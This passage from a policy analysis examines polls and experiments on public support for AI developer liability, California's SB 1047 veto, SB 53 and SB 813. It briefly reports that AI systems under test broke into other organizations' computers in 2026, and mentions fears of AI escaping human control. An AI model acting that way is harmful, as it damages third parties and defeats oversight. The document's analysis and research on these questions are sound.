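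In AIPI's October poll, Californians' highest priority was preventing catastrophic outcomes such as biological terrorism and cyberattacks, at 71%. Preventing human extinction scored 61%, and requiring safety audits before release scored 60%.

These scores came from MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), a method in which people repeatedly choose the best and worst items from small sets. Unlike ordinary rating questions, it doesn't let people call everything very important. AIPI showed respondents two policy goals at a time, in random combinations, and asked which they found most and least preferable. A goal's score is the percentage of times respondents preferred it when it was shown.

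The average score in such a contest is 50%, since every pair has one winner and one loser. If there are k goals and a person ranks one of them in position r, that goal should win this share of its pairings:

(k − r) / (k − 1)

AIPI's release wrongly called preventing bioterrorism "a top priority for 71%" of Californians. The goal beat other goals in 71% of pairings, which is a strong result but does not measure how many people ranked it first. If there were 11 goals and every Californian ranked this one fourth, it would win 7 of its 10 possible pairings and score 70%, although nobody had put it first. The 71% also cannot be compared with the 63% who supported liability, because the 63% is a share of people.

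A ranking of the dangers people worry about does not show who they think should pay for the harm. Voters who worry most about bioterrorism might prefer to rely on inspections, policing or limits on who can get the technology, rather than on liability. In the same September survey, 64% wanted a government organization to audit AI, and 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models while 23% supported it, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*.

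Liability may look less useful as the harm grows. A company can compensate the victim of a scam, but it may go bankrupt long before paying for a ruined city, and no payment helps people who have died. Someone could reasonably rank catastrophes as the greatest danger and still think lawsuits work better for bad medical advice than for catastrophes.

### Surveys of particular harms in 2025 and 2026

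By 2025 pollsters could ask about real lawsuits and incidents, and most of their questions concerned everyday harms. Support for liability was highest for harms to children. Grant Bailey, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family, reported that 90% of Americans, including 87% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters, thought AI companies should be open to legal action if their products contributed to harms such as suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction among children.

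Being open to legal action is a weaker condition than being liable, since a family can have the right to sue and still lose. Agreement close to 90% may also reflect a wish to protect children by any available means more than a view about liability. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin* reports equally one-sided support for banning chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors.

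Support was lower in a survey on suicide that did not single out children. DOAR (2026), a trial consulting company, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service. Two-thirds thought companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. Regular AI users were less likely to think so, and older people were more likely to. This share is close to AIPI's result for the virus two years earlier, despite the difference in harm. However, the surveys had different samples, and DOAR asked about responsibility, which does not necessarily mean paying damages.

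Whom people blame for routine mistakes depends on whether the pollster mentions the business that uses the model. YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors* covers more than 18,000 people in 17 markets. Asked who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gave inaccurate information, 54% chose the company using the chatbot and 26% chose its developer. AIPI's questions about "AI companies" did not offer the business using the model as a separate option, so part of the support for liability may have been for making some business pay, rather than the developer specifically.

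A British survey asked about harms closer to those in SB 1047. After AI systems being tested broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, YouGov asked the public who was most responsible for incidents like this. The company that built and deployed the system was chosen by 56%, individual researchers or engineers by 14%, and the organization whose computers the AI had entered by 7%. The survey also found that 64% supported legal liability for damage caused by companies' AI systems. The incidents were cyberattacks by models acting without a malicious user, one of the situations the bill covered, but the damage was far below $500 million.

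The surveys differed in country, population, wording and the list of parties to blame, as well as in the type of harm. Any of these differences could explain why people seemed to care most about harm to children, less about suicide and cyberattacks, and least about wrong answers.

### Experiments on responsibility

Academic researchers have compared harms more carefully, though they have mostly studied blame rather than liability. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans with no background in computer science. After reading short accounts of harm involving AI, participants on average ranked the user as most responsible, followed by the developer or deployer and then the AI system.

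The harms ranged from trivial to serious. In one account, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. In another, a restaurant's chatbot gave wrong information about allergies and a customer had a life-threatening reaction. These two accounts are close to an ideal comparison because the business and the type of mistake are the same but the harm is much greater in the second. However, Hou and colleagues were studying the effect of describing AI in human terms, so their paper gives only each party's average rank across all the accounts. They released the anonymized survey responses separately. Even the worst outcomes in their study fell well short of mass casualties.

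In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. After learning how American law defines fault, each participant divided responsibility for two of four harms: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants divided it among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that offers the system to the public). The researchers treated the split between deployer and developer as a matter for contracts between companies.

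The fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan were written so that the deployer had not caused the harm. Participants who judged both cases assigned the deployer no fault in 93 of 106 verdicts. In the other two cases, the deployer had contributed to the harm, and participants who judged both put its share of the fault between 25% and 50% in 54 of 93 verdicts.

These verdicts are a useful check on AIPI's finding that 75% of voters wanted developers to be liable for scams and deceptive politics. People may support such liability in general and still clear a company once they know what it did. The results fit fault-based liability better than strict liability, but the participants had just learned to look for carelessness, and nobody asked them whether a careful company should pay anyway.

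The four cases cannot show whether people are more willing to blame a company for some types of harm than for others. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately varied how large a part the deployer played, so its share of the blame reflects its role as well as the type of harm. All four cases also involved everyday harms rather than catastrophes.

None of these surveys or experiments randomly varied the size of a harm, from one victim to mass casualties, while keeping the rest of the story the same. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on public demands to punish AI, lists as an open question how "use context and resulting harm" affect the punishment people expect.

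### Victims, criminals and doubt

Voters might have several reasons to treat catastrophes differently from everyday harms, though AIPI's February poll shows little sign that they do. Some of these reasons could increase support for liability for catastrophes while others reduce it, so their effects could cancel out.

One possible explanation is that people often respond more strongly to one person they can picture than to a large number of strangers, which would increase support for liability for everyday harms. The 90% result on children fits this idea. But the highest support in AIPI's February poll, 84%, was for liability for fake political content, which has no particular victim.

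When people can picture a victim, they can also blame that victim for the harm. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants assigned the victim an average of 64% of the fault in the weight-loss case, where the victim had ignored a warning to see a doctor, and 41% in the lost-data case, where he had ignored two emails recommending backups. The residents of a city that loses power after a cyberattack have done nothing comparable. This could make jurors more generous to the victims of a catastrophe than to someone who followed a chatbot's weight-loss plan.

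Another possible difference is that a malicious user's actions come between the developer and the harm. If people thought that a criminal's choice excused the developer, they should be reluctant to support liability for bioterrorism. In February 2024, 67% supported liability over the virus, compared with 73% for unspecified harms five months earlier. That gap is barely larger than sampling error would explain, and a question about fake political content, which also involves misuse of a model, drew far more support than either.

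A later poll found little support for placing all responsibility on users. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters nationwide, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Only 8% preferred placing "all responsibility for illegal activity" on users, with no new regulation of developers, while 78% preferred mandatory safeguards against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to create biological weapons. The share choosing user responsibility rose to 17% when the alternative was a temporary ban on building more powerful systems.

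The question combined two issues, since a person might want only users to be held responsible for crimes and also want developers to build in safeguards. But the answers do suggest that most voters still expect something of developers when a user commits a crime. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) similarly found that participants blamed both developers and users to a large extent in every scenario. A poll that makes people choose between the two will miss those who want to hold both responsible.

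People also divide blame among several parties when there is no criminal. Of the 190 participants whose answers Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, 69 assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then told them that the law does not treat an AI system as a person and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Some of these increases only kept the other parties' shares in proportion, but in 26 verdicts the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase. One participant disagreed with shifting blame this way, writing that if a machine could not be accountable "its creator should bear the burden". Jurors might therefore not pass all of the machine's blame to the company behind it in a catastrophe caused by a model acting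 largely on its own.

The remaining explanation is that some people think AI could never cause a catastrophe and so have little reason to care who would pay for one, but there seem to be too few of them to lower support for liability much. In February 2024, 66% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents said powerful models were a bioterrorism risk and should be tested and contained, while 6% said they were not risky and should be widely available. The question followed a description of OpenAI's study, which may have raised respondents' concern.

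Opinion was more divided in a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the advocacy group Demand Progress. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said people could use AI in dangerous ways within a few years, such as to develop biological or nuclear weapons or blackmail users, while 17% said they could not and 20% were unsure. The share who expect a catastrophe is probably lower than 63%, because blackmail is far easier to imagine than a new nuclear weapon.

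Hou and colleagues tested something close to this explanation. They gave 97 of their participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one on how AI might seek power and escape human control. After reading them, participants viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But their average ranking of the developer or deployer's responsibility hardly changed, going from 1.96 to 2.01 on a scale where 1 means most responsible and 3 least. The data were about three times as likely if the articles had no effect on this ranking as if they had one.

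Frightening people about AI does not seem to make them blame developers more, at least for everyday harms. The participants never ranked anyone's responsibility for a catastrophe, so fear might have left them more willing to make a developer pay for one.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A researcher could settle much of this by writing several versions of one short story. In each, a criminal uses an AI model to write a program that breaks into computers. In the everyday version, the program empties one family's bank account. In the catastrophic version, it shuts down hospitals across a state and a thousand patients die. The versions are otherwise identical, and each person reads only one, chosen at random, so that nobody adjusts an answer to match an earlier one.

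All participants would then answer the same question about whether the company that developed the model should have to pay for the damage. They could choose "all of it", "part of it", "none of it" or "not sure". They would answer a separate question about what the criminal should pay, so that they could hold both responsible.

The researcher should also randomly vary whether the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, to separate support for fault-based liability from support for strict liability. Together, the two variations would show whether people demand more care or excuse less when the possible damage is enormous. Other versions could replace the criminal with a careless user or a model acting on its own.

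Such a study would need more people than most of the polls on SB 1047. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two levels of support, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 95% confidence level, each version needs about this many respondents:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% takes about 290 people per version, and detecting one between 70% and 75% takes about 1,250, assuming simple random samples. AIPI's February poll had an effective sample of only about 450 from its 1,103 interviews. With the same loss of precision, detecting the 5-point difference would take about 3,000 interviews per version.

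## How legislators and the governor used the polls

The groups that paid for polls on SB 1047 wanted to influence the legislature's votes and then the governor's decision, but there is little public sign that they influenced either. In the Assembly's floor debate, one member said the public wanted action, but nobody cited a poll. Newsom did not mention public opinion in his veto message. The poll results appeared mainly in press releases, a political newsletter and opinion articles.

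### Poll dates and decisions

| Date in 2024 | Decision | Polling on the bill by then |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | David Binder Research is still interviewing |
| 18 June and 2 July | Two Assembly committees approve it | Binder poll finished on 22 May |
| 15 August | Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | AIPI, 9 July and 4–5 August; Bold Decision, 9–12 August |
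| 28 August | Assembly passes it | AIPI's third poll; CalChamber promotes the Bold Decision result |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | YouGov, the joint AIPI poll and the university poll, all in September |

The Senate approved the bill by 32 to 1, according to the website California Compute, while interviewers for the first poll on it were still contacting voters, so the vote cannot have been a response to such polling.

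Ten days after AIPI finished its poll interviews, Wiener agreed to the August amendments, which removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement. Majorities in the poll had supported keeping the division and enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred.

Doubts about the division had come up in committee two months earlier. *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) is a transcript of the 18 June hearing, published by the nonprofit news organization CalMatters. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, said it was very difficult to hire people with the technical expertise the division would need. Wiener answered that the state would have to pay enough to attract them, and that he expected further changes to the division. Irwin then suggested giving it fewer tasks. Objections like Irwin's, together with Anthropic's letter in July, are a more likely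 source of the amendments than any poll.

The Appropriations Committee held no public debate where members could weigh the poll against those objections. It had 315 Senate bills on its "suspense file" that morning, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The file holds bills with a significant cost to the state, and the committee announces its decisions on them one after another without hearing testimony.

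### What legislators heard and said

At the June hearing, the sponsors' witnesses had two minutes each. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, told the committee that trust in the largest AI companies was crumbling. Neither she nor anyone else at the hearing cited the Binder poll, finished four weeks earlier, which had found widespread distrust of AI companies among voters.

Committee members mostly asked practical questions. Irwin asked what harm waiting would do and how long safety tests took. Chris Painter of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models, estimated that testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars, or a few percent of a $100 million training run. None of the published poll questions gave respondents such an estimate. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair,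 wanted more time to hear from the companies the bill would affect.

Wiener told the committee that "the fundamental objection really boils down to the liability piece", and he answered it by stressing how little liability the bill created. He said he had refused requests to include strict liability, a licensing requirement and a right for private citizens to sue. He also said that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done its safety evaluation. That made the bill sound narrower than it was, because the June version allowed civil penalties before any harm.

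AIPI's respondents liked developer liability more than they liked the bill, but in committee the bill's author treated liability as a drawback that he had kept as small as possible. He may have judged that the members he needed to persuade worried more about driving away companies than about disappointing voters.

The argument continued two weeks later in the Judiciary Committee, where Wiener and two sponsors' witnesses presented the bill without citing a poll (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Laura Bennett, speaking for CalChamber, compared a developer to the designer of a car engine. She said a law like SB 1047 would require the designer to certify that nobody could use the engine to build an unreasonably dangerous car, and would make the designer automatically liable if somebody did. Her comparison fits strict liability, which Wiener had told the June hearing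 he rejected, and shows how easily even people who had studied the bill could confuse the two kinds of liability.

Five members spoke when SB 1047 reached the Assembly floor on 28 August, and all of them supported it. The CalMatters transcript of the debate gives their reasons:

- Steve Bennett, who presented the bill for Wiener, called it "a light touch" that only required companies to check their own work.
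- Devon Mathis, a Republican, wanted large technology companies to follow at least some rules, and mentioned failures of power grids and water systems.
- Jim Wood admitted that he knew very little about AI. He recalled that Congress had taken five years to follow California's law on surprise medical bills.
- Rick Chavez Zbur read out part of the definition of critical harm.
- Al Muratsuchi cited a warning by one of AI's "godfathers" that the technology might threaten all of humanity. He had also asked a sponsor whether the bill would drive developers out of the state.

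Bennett came closest to citing a poll when he said in his closing speech that "the public wants us to do something". He gave no figure or source, and he did not say that the public wanted SB 1047 itself, although every poll except CalChamber's would have supported that claim.

He also called it "a close bill", and the vote was consistent with that. Wood, who was presiding, called for votes eight times, compared with three for most bills that day, before announcing 41 in favor and 9 against. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. Of the 77 members who had answered the morning roll call, 27 had not yet voted on SB 1047.

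The announced tally was probably not final, since members can add their votes later in the day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records 76 votes for SB 897, a school attendance bill that had 49 when Wood announced its result.

No opponent spoke, so the debate does not show whether CalChamber's poll, which Politico had just reported, affected anyone's vote. Legislators may also have discussed polls in private meetings or in the Senate, which these transcripts do not cover. But supporters in the Assembly had an obvious chance to cite public opinion before a close vote and instead talked about Congress, medical bills and power grids, which suggests they did not consider it one of their best arguments.

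The sequence of events does not suggest that polls drove votes either. Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% to 70% over the summer, while the bill went from near-unanimous approval in the Senate to a struggle for votes in the Assembly. But these were different chambers, and the opposition had become better organized in the meantime. Wiener said in June that most of the criticism had begun only about two months earlier.

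### Polls in the press

Wiener used polls outside the chamber. His office's statement on the Assembly vote cited AIPI's finding about tech workers, and he attacked the wording of CalChamber's question when a reporter asked about it.

Advocates on both sides timed their poll releases to the decisions on the bill. CalChamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter shortly before the floor vote, and AIPI released its third poll at about the same time. In September, 12 days before Newsom's deadline, the sponsors published their national poll on whether he should sign the bill.

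After the veto, supporters of the bill used the polls to accuse Newsom of ignoring the public. One of the sponsors, Economic Security California Action, did so in the title of a press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The AI newsletter Transformer went further in *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which lists the general public among those "urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill", alongside scientists, actors and unions.

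Polling showed that most respondents approved of SB 1047 after the pollster described it to them, not that most Californians urged the governor to sign it. Supporters counted a little over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. That is a lot for a technical bill, but California has more than 22 million registered voters, so if each call came from a different voter, about one in 5,500 called.

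### Why broad support put little pressure on politicians

In its July poll, AIPI asked respondents whether they supported the bill, whether Newsom should sign it, and how their own representative should vote. Each question was closer than the last to what politicians had to decide.

| Question, July 2024 | For the bill | Against | Not sure | For, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
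| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Newsom should sign or veto it | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |
| Own representative should vote yes or no | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

The balance among people with an opinion hardly changed, but the share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%. Some respondents said they liked the bill but would not tell a politician what to do about it, which suggests they did not hold their opinion very firmly.

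The poll also asked whether a legislator's vote on SB 1047 would affect respondents' own votes. Forty-seven percent said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who supported the bill, and 16% said less likely. Since 59% supported the bill, at least 21% of the sample supported it but were not more likely to vote for a legislator who did.

The gap between 38% and 16% almost certainly exaggerates how many votes a legislator would gain by supporting the bill. Respondents had just spent several minutes reading about AI, and it is easy to say that an issue would matter. By November, most would not know how their representative had voted on SB 1047. They would be choosing between candidates who also disagreed about taxes, housing and crime, and many would choose their usual party.

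An issue's salience is how much weight it carries when people decide how to vote, and a popular issue can have low salience. The published polls on SB 1047 did not measure how voters ranked the bill against other concerns, but economic worries came first in the Latino Community Foundation's survey.

An invented example shows why a politician might ignore a large majority. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and 62% support a bill while 25% oppose it, as in the joint poll. The supporters care only mildly, so 1 in 200 would change their vote over it. The opponents care more, and 1 in 50 would. A legislator who votes for the bill then gains

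100,000 × 0.62 × 1/200 = 310 votes

and loses

100,000 × 0.25 × 1/50 = 500 votes.

The legislator ends up 190 votes worse off by siding with a majority of more than two to one. Nobody measured the actual rates for SB 1047, and members of the public who opposed the bill may have cared as little about it as those who supported it.

Legislators face pressure from lobbyists as well as voters. A company that might face a penalty of $10 million or more has good reason to follow every amendment, hire lobbyists and ask for meetings, unlike a voter who mildly favors the bill. Wood told the Assembly that some of his colleagues "have been lobbied" to wait for the federal government. Irwin had said in June that SB 1047 was all the committee had been hearing about for six months.

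In deciding whether to veto the bill, Newsom had even less to fear from the polls than legislators did, because term limits prevented him from running for governor again.

### The veto message

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 chose which models to regulate by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. MPR News (2024) quotes his warning that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He also argued that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and would have applied strict standards to a large system's basic functions even if nobody used it for anything risky. And he was concerned about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good.

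In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He added that any state law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. The message contains no objection to holding developers liable for catastrophes, although this had been CalChamber's central complaint. It does not mention polls or what Californians wanted.

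Newsom's argument that small models can be as dangerous as large ones supports covering more companies, while his concern about innovation supports burdening fewer. A law could address both by regulating risky uses of AI rather than the building of models, which is roughly what the trade associations had proposed. But such a law would do little about stolen models or models that behave dangerously on their own, two of the situations for which SB 1047 required precautions.

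The polls could not have settled this disagreement because none of the published questions mentioned the $100 million threshold or asked whether size was a sensible way to decide which models to regulate. A voter who supported the bill in every poll could still have agreed with Newsom's objection.

California Compute reports that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that September, so he did not oppose AI regulation in general. One of them, AB 2655, addressed deceptive election deepfakes and passed its final Assembly vote on the same day as SB 1047. AIPI's national poll in February had found strong support for liability both when AI is used to make political deepfakes and when it helps someone make a virus, so popularity alone does not explain which bills he signed.

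MPR News also quotes Wiener's reply that companies building "an extremely powerful technology" would now face no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He said Congress's "continuing paralysis" made state action necessary.

### Two explanations of the veto

Many of the bill's supporters thought the technology industry had overpowered the public. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to a "pressure campaign" by an industry that especially did not want to be liable for the harm its models caused. Fortune's news report *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) confirms that the lobbying was intense and notes that the bill would in practice have set a national standard.

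Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had obtained the wording of CalChamber's question, made the fullest case in The Guardian in October. He reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress then wrote to the governor asking for a veto, and a partner at the firm was the first to publish their letter. According to Lovely, the first three signatories, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. He thought Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill, which cited the letter, probably ended the bill's chances.

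Lovely contrasted this with "six statewide polls" that presented arguments on both sides. He wrote that they had found strong majorities for SB 1047 and that support had risen over time, but he did not list them. Only four of the statewide polls described so far fit his description: AIPI's three from July and August and the joint poll in September. The Binder, university and CalChamber polls did not present arguments from both sides. Lovely may have counted polls whose results are hard to find, or some that did not really present both sides.

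Lovely's claim about the trend is only partly right. Support reached 70% in late August, but it was 62% in the joint poll, the last of the four. He acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for the surveys he cited. He could have addressed concerns about bias by citing the university poll, which neither side funded.

The other explanation is that the polls measured reactions to a short description, while Newsom had to judge a long and technical bill. On this view he did not defy the public, because the public had never formed an opinion about whether regulation should depend on computing power or what counts as reasonable care. Representatives are supposed to study such details for people who don't have time to.

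The available evidence counts against the extreme version of each explanation. Lovely quotes opponents who said "literally no one wants this", but the university poll shows they were wrong. The poll's description of the bill was only a few words long and contained no frightening examples, yet supporters outnumbered opponents by almost four to one. Californians leaned toward the bill, even if many knew very little about it.

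It is harder to show that Newsom gave in to lobbyists against his own judgment. That would require evidence that he had intended to sign the bill and changed his mind under pressure, such as records of meetings or testimony from his staff. Lovely mostly shows who had money and access. The contributions he lists went to members of Congress, who had no vote on a state bill, and politicians from Silicon Valley might oppose such a bill because many of their constituents work in technology. Lobbyists also supply arguments, and Newsom could have found some of them convincing.

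Low public interest in SB 1047 makes it easier to reconcile the two explanations for the veto, Newsom's own view of the policy and industry lobbying. If voters had cared intensely about the bill, Newsom would have had to answer them, and his veto message would probably have mentioned what they wanted. Because they cared only mildly, he was free to follow his own view, and the industry's lobbyists faced little public resistance. The veto alone does not show which of the two mattered more.

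Newsom's response to a later bill would be better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. If his main objection was the size threshold, he would likely have rejected later bills that applied only to the largest models. If the industry's dislike of liability was decisive, he would likely have been willing to sign a bill that kept the threshold and dropped the liability.

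## California after the veto: a law without catastrophe liability

Governor Newsom signed a second AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, SB 53, in late September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. Like SB 1047, it covers catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause, but it relies on disclosure. Developers must publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe and report dangerous incidents. The law adds no duty to pay for the damage if prevention fails. Wiener's office wrote in a September 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

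### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models from theft.

Developers above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report dangers or violations, but not contractors.

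The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047. The SB 53 column is based on *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the law aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage |
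| Standard for precautions | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No such rule |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty, for a model with $100 million of training compute | $10 million, then $30 million for a later violation | $1 million per violation |
| Harm or imminent danger needed for a penalty | Yes | No |
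| Damages the state could seek | No cap | None |

Suppose a large developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and the developer skips the test for one model. Criminals then use that model to do $1 billion of damage to a power company. The Attorney General could seek at most $1 million for the skipped test. If the framework had never promised that test, skipping it would probably not have violated SB 53. The power company could still sue for negligence under existing law, and the broken promise might help its case.

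SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The state can fine a developer for failing to publish a framework or for ignoring it, even if nobody has been hurt or put in danger.

SB 53 enacts roughly half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It requires developers to write and publish their own safety protocols, but omits the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had also proposed.

### Why liability disappeared

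The committee's September analysis gives no reason for leaving liability out of the bill. The most likely reason is the bill's origin. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate the largest models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

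According to the committee, the report emphasizes transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and the question of which developers a law should cover. One passage compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, and proposes making companies disclose what they know. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out these recommendations.

The July version of the bill already relied on a civil penalty and gave the state no damages to pursue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so later bargaining does not explain the omission. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature then weakened the bill by removing audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act had similar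 aims, and the version then awaiting the governor's decision allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Wiener also had a tactical reason to drop liability, since he had told the Assembly in 2024 that liability was the fundamental objection to SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, which left liability out, and praised its "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. CalChamber and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, said they would oppose SB 53 unless the legislature amended it.

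CalChamber still objected to the $1 million fine, which it thought excessive for what might be a paperwork error. It also complained that the bill ignored small companies, which "can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models". A year earlier, its pollster had asked voters about a bill that would fine "small startup companies".

Opinion data seems to have played no part. The September analysis quotes letters from both sides at length and lists dozens of supporters, but it cites no poll. SB 53's contents also suggest this, since the bill kept a public cloud computing platform, which had 54% support in AIPI's July 2024 poll, but dropped liability for catastrophic harms, which had 70%.

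Newsom's signing of SB 53 is also evidence about why he vetoed SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it chose models by size and cost. Yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a test based on the company's revenue, although his own experts had cautioned against thresholds of that kind. The size threshold therefore probably did not decide the veto. This makes the industry's dislike of liability only somewhat more plausible as an explanation, because SB 53 also dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom had also asked for a law based on expert evidence, and by 2025 he had a report to cite.

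### The Carnegie survey

*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a long survey on AI that neither side of the SB 1047 campaign had commissioned. YouGov interviewed 1,601 California adults in English or Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. The margin of error was 3.4 points.

The survey's backers had links to the debate over SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment, whose president had helped lead the governor's working group, published the survey in October 2025. The Omidyar Network, whose chief executive later praised SB 53 in the press release from Wiener's office, paid for it. The researchers write that they alone chose the questions.

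| Statement or policy | Agree or support | Of which strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and give a detailed plan for preventing harm | 77% | 57% |
| The state should protect whistleblowers at technology companies that use AI illegally | 79% | 60% |
| Organizations investing in AI tools should help establish guidelines for safe use | 72% | Not in the paper |
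| Making AI safe needs a nationwide effort across civil society, industry, government and universities | 67% | Not in the paper |
| The state should create a public cloud computing platform | 45% | Not in the paper |

The figure for tests and plans is the same as support for SB 1047 in the sponsors' first poll. Tests and plans are also the part of SB 1047 that most resembles SB 53. But respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, especially when nobody mentions a downside. Most respondents also agreed that the companies should help write the guidelines, which some supporters of regulation would consider a conflict of interest.

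The last two questions, about guidelines and a nationwide effort, concern who should make AI safe. Klaus and colleagues report no question on liability of any kind, including who should pay when AI causes harm.

Their results complicate the idea that catastrophes worry the public most. Asked which AI risks concerned them most, 72% of Californians chose loss of privacy, 65% spam or fraud, and 56% loss of human control over AI. Only 38% chose AI help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, the example pollsters had used most often in questions about SB 1047. In AIPI's 2023 poll, by contrast, Californians' highest priority had been preventing biological terrorism and cyberattacks. Klaus and colleagues note that low awareness might explain the weapons result. The question format matters too, because AIPI asked people to compare policy goals, while the Carnegie survey let them select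 as many worries as they liked.

California pollsters survey enough people for a careful experiment on liability. The Berkeley IGS Poll's *Tabulations from an April 2026 Poll of California Voter Opinions on Democracy* (2026), for example, covers 5,962 registered voters, but its questions were about democracy and voting.

### Bills that would limit liability

In 2025 and 2026, legislators also considered bills that would have protected developers from lawsuits, moving the law in the opposite direction from SB 1047.

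California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the Attorney General authorize private organizations to certify AI models and applications as safe. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defense in court against any claim except intentional misconduct. The defense would have applied to both everyday harms and catastrophes. Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill.

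The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for a 29 April hearing, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee thought certifiers competing for customers would have reason to lower their standards, and that certified developers would have little reason to look for new dangers. It called SB 1047 a "floor" for AI governance and SB 813 a "ceiling".

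McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence otherwise. The injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would have helped developers much less than immunity. CalChamber and TechNet opposed the original bill despite the immunity, partly because the bill kept industry out of the certifying organizations.

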